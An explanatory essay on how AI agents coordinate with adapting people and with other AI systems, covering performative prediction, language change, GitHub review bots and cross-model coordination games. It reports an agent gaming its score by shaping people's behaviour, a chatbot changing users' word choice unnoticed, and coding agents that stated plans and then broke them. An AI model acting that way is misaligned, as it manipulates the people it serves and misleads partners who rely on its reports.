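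| Whose behaviour the designer measures | Share choosing A | Score for playing A | Score for playing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before deployment | 70% | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| People used to an AI that plays A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| People used to an AI that plays B | 10% | 0.10 | 1.08 |

The old data favour A, so the designer deploys an agent that plays A and earns 0.9 once people have adapted. Retraining on the new data makes A look even better, so this agent is stable. An agent that plays B would also be stable and would earn the optimal 1.08, but the designer can't discover this by refitting the agent to data from people who are used to A.

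Retraining and other methods that look for stable models can settle on the worst one available, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows. Accurate predictions after deployment don't guarantee a good model either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape people's behaviour and still make forecasts that are hard to tell from the true outcomes.

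In other cases retraining never settles. If a navigation app sends drivers down the quieter of two roads, that road fills up, and the next update sends them down the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and people's behaviour changes only a little when the model does. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing, and an abrupt choice between A and B doesn't meet them.

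Another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a forecaster can sometimes improve its score by influencing people, even when this makes its forecast less accurate. In a version with illustrative numbers, the true chance of an event is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5), so a higher forecast makes the event likelier. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, and therefore stable. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, although the true chance is then only 77%. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast pushes the chance further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict. An agent trained to maximise its score after people adapt could likewise score higher by making its partners more predictable, whether or not that helps them.

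### How much people have changed

Professional Go players have adapted to AI. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

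Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier. Before the programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09. Memorising the programs' choices can't explain all of the improvement, because the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the grading program's choice also improved. However, the study had no comparison group and a program graded the moves, so part of the rise may reflect players adopting a style that programs rate highly. Either way, a model of professionals built from games before 2016 would describe later players poorly.

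Conversation with chatbots seems to change how people talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted speech. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the usage of other words that had followed the same path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts, it appeared 7% less often than estimated.

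Anderson and Galpin (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also found a moderate rise in words associated with AI in 22.1 million words of unscripted speech. They left open whether AI caused the rise or the language was changing anyway.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the break was so short, the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

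People also act differently when they know a partner is artificial. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people became more selfish when some players were computerised. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games, including a coordination game. Hu and colleagues hid which Hanabi partners were programs, so their scores may not carry over to agents that people can identify as artificial.

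Collecting data can change behaviour as well. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some players of the ultimatum game that their decisions would train an AI. WashU Arts & Sciences, which describes five experiments with roughly 200–300 people each, reports that these players were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything. Records from such players would overstate how often other people refuse unfair offers.

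Some effects reach people who never interact with the agent. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people were less willing to punish an unfair human after dealing with an unfair algorithm. A designer who measures only how people treat the agent would miss this effect.

### Whether retraining can keep up

People switched bottles within three trials with the robot arm and picked up a chatbot's words within one session. Retraining is too slow to keep up with such changes, so an agent has to adapt during play, as the robot did. Go play and the language in podcasts changed over months or years, so a designer has time to collect new records.

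Slow change creates a different problem in the game with A and B. Suppose the share of people choosing each option closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its final value every week. If the designer deploys the agent that plays B, 41% of people choose B after two weeks. Playing A would still score higher with them, so a designer who retrains then goes back to A. After three weeks the share is 46%, and a designer who retrains keeps B. The B agent's weekly score overtakes that of an agent playing A after 11 weeks, and its total score does so after 28. A designer who relied on a two-month trial would therefore reject the better agent.

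Waiting for people to settle may not be enough either. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour. But use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample across all topics. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a mark of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the speakers. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates.

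The most direct way to measure D(π) is to deploy different agents to separate groups, such as towns, and leave them there long enough for people to adapt. This is much more expensive than testing with people who don't adapt, because each candidate agent needs its own population. If people didn't change, the same 1,000 could test 100 candidates.

People in a town also influence each other, so each town may count as only one independent draw. With 20 towns per agent and scores from 0 to 1.2, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.36, twice the advantage of playing B. This is the worst case, and the results would be more precise if the towns behaved alike. Even then, a designer could realistically compare only a few agents, and would have to choose them using simulations or short trials. The target can still be defined and tested, but the test becomes slow and necessarily changes the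 people who take part.

### When an agent may change its partners

An agent that plays B eventually makes most people in the example better off, because a match on B gives them 1.2 too. But at first it matches only 30% of people, and the 10% who never switch from A get nothing from it. Those mismatches may be acceptable if they waste a few seconds, but not if they cause a crash.

The agent's score also doesn't show who benefits. If a match on B gave the company 1.2 and the customer only 0.5, the company's calculation would be the same and still favour B. A designer therefore has to measure the partner's payoff separately, as Loftin and colleagues do in their bound. They nevertheless describe the agent's fixed strategy as "coercive", because the partner can only respond to it.

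Sometimes a system's whole purpose is to influence people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that someone will develop a medical condition in order to prevent it. Patients would presumably welcome a change that made the prediction wrong. It seems reasonable to judge other agents by whether the people affected would agree to the change if they understood it beforehand, and whether those who refuse can still get acceptable service. Asking people only afterwards is less reliable, because the agent may have changed their preferences as well as their behavior.

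The adaptive robot arm does fairly well by this standard. The researchers told participants that it might not follow their inputs, and the arm gave way to people who insisted. But the researchers had decided which bottle was better, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept such guidance when the choice matters to them. The chatbot's influence on vocabulary does worse because people can't refuse a change they don't notice, although picking up the word "mug" does little harm.

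A designer can build part of this standard into the target by requiring a minimum score with people as they were before deployment, then choosing the agent with the highest J(π, D(π)) among those that meet it. In the example, a minimum of 0.5 rules out the agent that plays B, which starts at 0.36, but a minimum of 0.3 allows it. Human-regularised training also favours existing conventions. This protects people from unwanted change but makes the agent less likely to lead them to a better convention.

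## When the partner is another AI system

An agent that suits people well may still spend much of its time with partners that are not people. Programs already bargain with other programs and review code that other programs wrote. If AI systems are a share s of an agent's partners, its average score is

J(π, D) = (1 − s) · J(π, people) + s · J(π, AI systems).

As s grows, whatever a designer has learned by studying people accounts for less of the total.

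### Counting meetings between AI systems

Published figures cover meetings between AI systems only in particular places, so they aren't enough to work out s for agents in general. Some of the most detailed come from GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to shared code as "pull requests". *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. Of these, 12,975 had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 of those (59%), and at least one person took part in reviewing the other 5,350. Agents also wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments. These figures leave out maintainers who read a change without commenting, as well as all changes that people wrote.

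The fact that one agent reviewed another's work doesn't show that the two worked well together. Fatima, Nawaz and Abrar (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, analysed 7,416 comments that reviewer bots left on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. Pull requests with more of these comments took longer to resolve, and the comments on them were lower in quality on average. It also matters whether the author and the reviewer are the same product, since that is closer to self-play than to working with an unfamiliar partner. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) separates same-product pairs from mixed pairs, which its authors believe is a first at this scale.

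The best-known figure for markets comes from *Project Deal*, in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. According to ForkLog, 69 employees took part with $100 each. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Every negotiator was an AI system, so s was 1, but only because Anthropic designed the market that way. The agents were also all versions of Claude. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions people had written for a competition. That number reflects how many pairings the organisers ran, not how often businesses let agents negotiate for them.

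There is good evidence that AI systems now interact in real work, but much less evidence of how often. A designer would have to measure s for each agent, because it could be near zero for a tutor and near one for a program that reviews code written by agents.

### Few models, quickly replaced

AI partners are in some ways easier to study than people. A few companies supply the leading models, and a designer can have one of them play the same game a thousand times overnight. But those games provide evidence about only one model. If an agent will only ever meet four models, testing all four covers the whole population. If the four are a random sample of the models it will meet over several years, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful.

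Models also change quickly. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Based on Epoch AI's listed release dates, Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 16 days in 2025 before o3 overtook it.

Older models can stay in use after a new one tops the ranking, so an agent's partners probably change more slowly than the ranking does. But companies do withdraw models. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had to replace Grok 4.1 Fast with Grok 4.5 in a late experiment for *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* because the older model had been deprecated.

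This matters more because new models can behave differently from the ones they replace. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 took the safe action about 75% of the time, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol took it 6–11% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations differ in how they cooperate. Even one model can amount to several partners, since its behaviour depends on its instructions. Hayler and colleagues changed how often some models took the safe action just by translating the game into German.

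Designers can therefore sample AI partners, but the results go out of date quickly. A designer who relies on the results has to repeat the tests whenever an important model changes.

### Matching and crossing

It would be convenient if agents suited to people also suited each other, because a designer could then ignore s. In a matching game this works. An agent that always says "heads" scores 0.86 with people like Schelling's respondents, and two such agents succeed every time. (If people split almost evenly, designers with different samples might pick different words.)

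Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing where exactly one must go. They score 1 if one goes and the other yields, and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people yield, an agent that always goes averages 0.7 with people, and one that always yields averages 0.3. Going is the best response to people, but two agents that always go will collide whenever they meet.

The table gives the average score of three kinds of agent, assuming all the AI systems are of the same kind. Agents in the last column always go when they meet a person. When they meet each other, they follow a shared rule, such as letting the car on the right go first.

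| Share of partners that are AI systems | Always go | Copy people (go 30% of the time) | Go with people, follow a rule with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Once more than 40% of partners are AI systems, agents that copy people do better than agents that always go, because agents that copy people vary in what they do.

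Agents that work well with people will work well with each other only if the best response to people is also a good response to itself. This is true in a matching task, because every agent chooses what most people choose. When a task needs complementary roles, the agents conflict because they all take the role that most people leave open, which only one agent can fill.

The opposite failure is also possible. If most people go, the best response is to yield, and two agents that yield will wait for each other. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. The same caution works well with assertive human drivers. One video can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside toy games.

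### Models from different companies

Language models might do better than these simple agents because they can reason about who their partner is. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games, including one called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob or leave it off, without losing points either way. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either names the animal, which gains the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or stops and gains half a point.

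The light can tell Bob the answer only if both players know whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, and always guesses, signalling earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain, so signalling is better only if q is above 0.75.

The researchers had five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) write programs that could play both roles. They told the models that the programs would play with independently written partners. When one program played both roles, the average score was 9.75. When programs from different models played together, the average was −0.51, far below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall.

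Models that played directly, without writing a program first, made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "on" for cat, and GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but it chose one anyway to avoid paying for the wall.

Hayler and colleagues later tested three newer models as Alice. The table shows how often each removed the wall at different settings for how much it reasons before answering:

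| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these three, but it lowered the score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.23 to 0.86. Qwen3-14B, which is far weaker at mathematics and coding, removed the wall more than 95% of the time when it saw a dog. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat an unfamiliar partner.

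Meaningful labels sometimes solved the problem. In another game, where the safe option was worth 8, programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 because nearly all of them paired the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order. But labels can also conflict with payoffs. When one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

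The study also included a version of the crossing in which two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel with a narrow middle and lose a point for every turn until they have swapped places. Each program that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote completed the swap in five turns when it controlled both players. When the researchers paired programs that the model had written on separate occasions, two of the three pairs failed. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always swapped places when they played turn by turn with copies of themselves, probably because a player who sees that both are stuck can try something else.

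### Copies and crowds

Two copies of one model have an advantage over strangers, because each can predict its partner's choices from what it would do itself. Designers in other-play research hoped for a similar advantage between partners trained by the same algorithm. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single round with copies of themselves, without communication. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

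Several smaller models scored above zero when they had to choose the same action and below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones, as the crossing example suggests. But copies don't always clash, and two newer models did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven kinds of game, including the one that requires different actions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five. To save money, the researchers left both out of the harder games with four to six players, where most of the smaller models did badly.

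Other work suggests that agents have difficulty coordinating in larger groups. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that stronger models can worsen the collective result when agents compete for a limited resource. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to adjust their guesses without talking to each other. Some agents recognised that the group was oscillating but couldn't work out how to stop it.

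Groups find it easier to agree on a name if they have time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of one model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters as the name, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. It could remember only its last five games and didn't know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 also agreed.

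Testing agents individually would not have shown which letter groups would settle on. Llama 3.1 70B, choosing between Q and M with no memory of earlier games, picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third game it was picking M 56% of the time, and groups tended to settle on M. A designer who tests AI partners one at a time could therefore miss the convention they will follow as a group.

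Conventions can also be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the losing letter, and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. Depending on the model and the letter, it took from 2% of the group, or one agent in 48, to 67%. Each group contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when products from different companies mix. None of the four models tested is recent.

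### Whether models choose what people would choose

If models had learned the same focal points as people, they could use them to coordinate with people and with each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, models that had to match a partner did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, models tended to choose whatever was central in the list or pattern, while people also used other cues.

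More reasoning didn't help. In the same tests, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. Choosing the first option fails whenever the partner sees the list in another order.

Models did better in a card game where one player sees which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card of their own as a hint. When none of their cards resembles the target, a person will show the odd one out, expecting the partner to rule out the cards it does resemble. Hayler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, pairing each with the other three. In three types of situation, the models always gave the hint a person would give, and in the hardest type they did so 94% of the time. Their partners guessed correctly in at least 92% of games of every type. These percentages are approximate,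 with only 12 games per model and type, but models from four companies clearly coordinated well where people have an obvious way to play.

### Adding AI systems to the population

The simplest response to the objection is to include AI systems in the partner distribution, in the proportion the agent meets them. This changes the definition of human compatibility but not the method. It is also easy to do, because AI partners are always available. Even a short test with a copy of itself would show that an agent that always goes will collide at the crossing.

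Training on the wider population is riskier than testing on it. Suppose half of an agent's partners are AI systems that always go. An agent that also goes averages 0.35, and one that yields averages 0.65, so the designer should make it yield. But yielding lowers its score with people from 0.70 to 0.30, so people get a worse partner because of how other companies' agents behave. A designer can avoid this by setting a minimum score with people, or by having the agent treat the two groups differently if it can tell them apart.

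Other designers will also respond. If they all switch to yielding, their agents wait for each other and the average falls to 0.15, so each designer has a reason to switch back. When half the partners are AI systems, the only stable outcome in which all agents use the same strategy is that each goes with 70% probability, for an average of 0.5. This is the problem of partners who adapt, except that here the partners are other companies revising their products.

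A test's result can also depend on the conditions under which the partners meet. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which programs negotiated prices on behalf of shippers and carriers. When carriers were scarce, a carrier program trained by reinforcement learning beat all eight of its rivals. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62% to 16%. The study also tested nine language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, against the two strongest programs of other kinds. The language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none, so a test population of only language models would leave out some of the most effective negotiators.

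### Agreeing on a protocol

Designers can agree on how their agents will drive, though they can't tell people how to. If the rule at the crossing is that the car on the right goes first, two agents can get a perfect score without either having to guess what the other will do. The rule still works when one model replaces another, as long as the new model follows it.

An agent must recognise which partners use the rule, but it can tolerate some errors. Suppose half its partners are AI systems, and each agent independently mistakes one partner in ten for the other kind. An agent then averages about 0.68 with people and 0.90 with other agents, or 0.79 overall. That is below the 0.85 it would average with perfect recognition, but far above the 0.35 for agents that always go.

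The rule works only if every company adopts it, and writing a separate rule for every situation is impossible. Hayler and colleagues therefore tried a general principle, called a coordination-friendly definition. Under the version they wrote by hand, a model should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, or on an assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. In Cat & Dog, they paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the principle, but every combination scored exactly 5 with it. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable.

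This safety lowers scores when partners could learn from each other. In a ten-round game much like Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8. With the principle, both averaged 50, because they took the safe option every round and never formed a convention.

The principle also works poorly for crossings, where someone has to accept an arbitrary role. In one game, two players must get across a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. When two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast followed the principle, the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because each waited for the other to step on. The average score still improved from −150 to −16, since the game penalizes waiting much less than a collapse. Hayler and colleagues prefer agents that are too cautious to agents that rely on conventions nobody shares. That seems right for cars, but a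 general principle can't replace a specific rule about who goes first.

Letting agents talk isn't enough either. In *Sanzaru* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna defused 90% of simulated bombs when one agent had all the information and tools, and 41% when the researchers divided the information and tools among three agents. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents often told each other their plans and then didn't follow them. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that in one coordination game, some agents did slightly better without a communication channel. A protocol has to specify what a message commits the sender to, and agents have to keep those commitments.

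### Keeping to human conventions

Designers could instead have every agent behave in ways people can understand, whether its partner is a person or a program. Agents then wouldn't need to tell the two apart, and people could follow what the agents are doing and step in. Human habits are also a convenient standard because no company owns them and most of them change slowly. The card game results suggest that models have already learned many of them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* also found that ideas from research on human negotiators, such as the value of warmth and planning, helped explain which AI negotiators did well.

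The crossing example is a weaker objection than it seems, because the agents there knew only how often people yield, not when. Suppose people yield 45% of the time when they arrive first and 95% of the time when they arrive second, so the average is still 70%. An agent that arrives first should go, which works with 95% of people, and an agent that arrives second should yield, which works with 55%. An agent that follows this rule averages 0.75 with people instead of 0.70, and two such agents never collide, because one of them always arrives first.

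Agents suited to people can suit each other even when their roles must differ, as long as both agents can see a cue that affects people's behavior enough to change an agent's best action. If people yielded 55% of the time when they arrived first and 85% when they arrived second, the average would be the same, but an agent's best action would always be to go, so two such agents would collide again. Many human conventions assign roles by a visible cue, such as who arrived first or who made the telephone call that was cut off. A designer who records the cue along with the action gives the agent a chance to learn these conventions.

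Human conventions will sometimes be slower than a code that only machines can use, so two agents that negotiate thousands of times a day have a reason to develop one. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, groups of agents settled on conventions that nobody had chosen for them, and in some cases a single agent that kept using a different convention was enough to replace the group's. A company that wants its agents to remain readable to people would therefore have to keep testing them in groups after release, including groups that contain other companies' agents.
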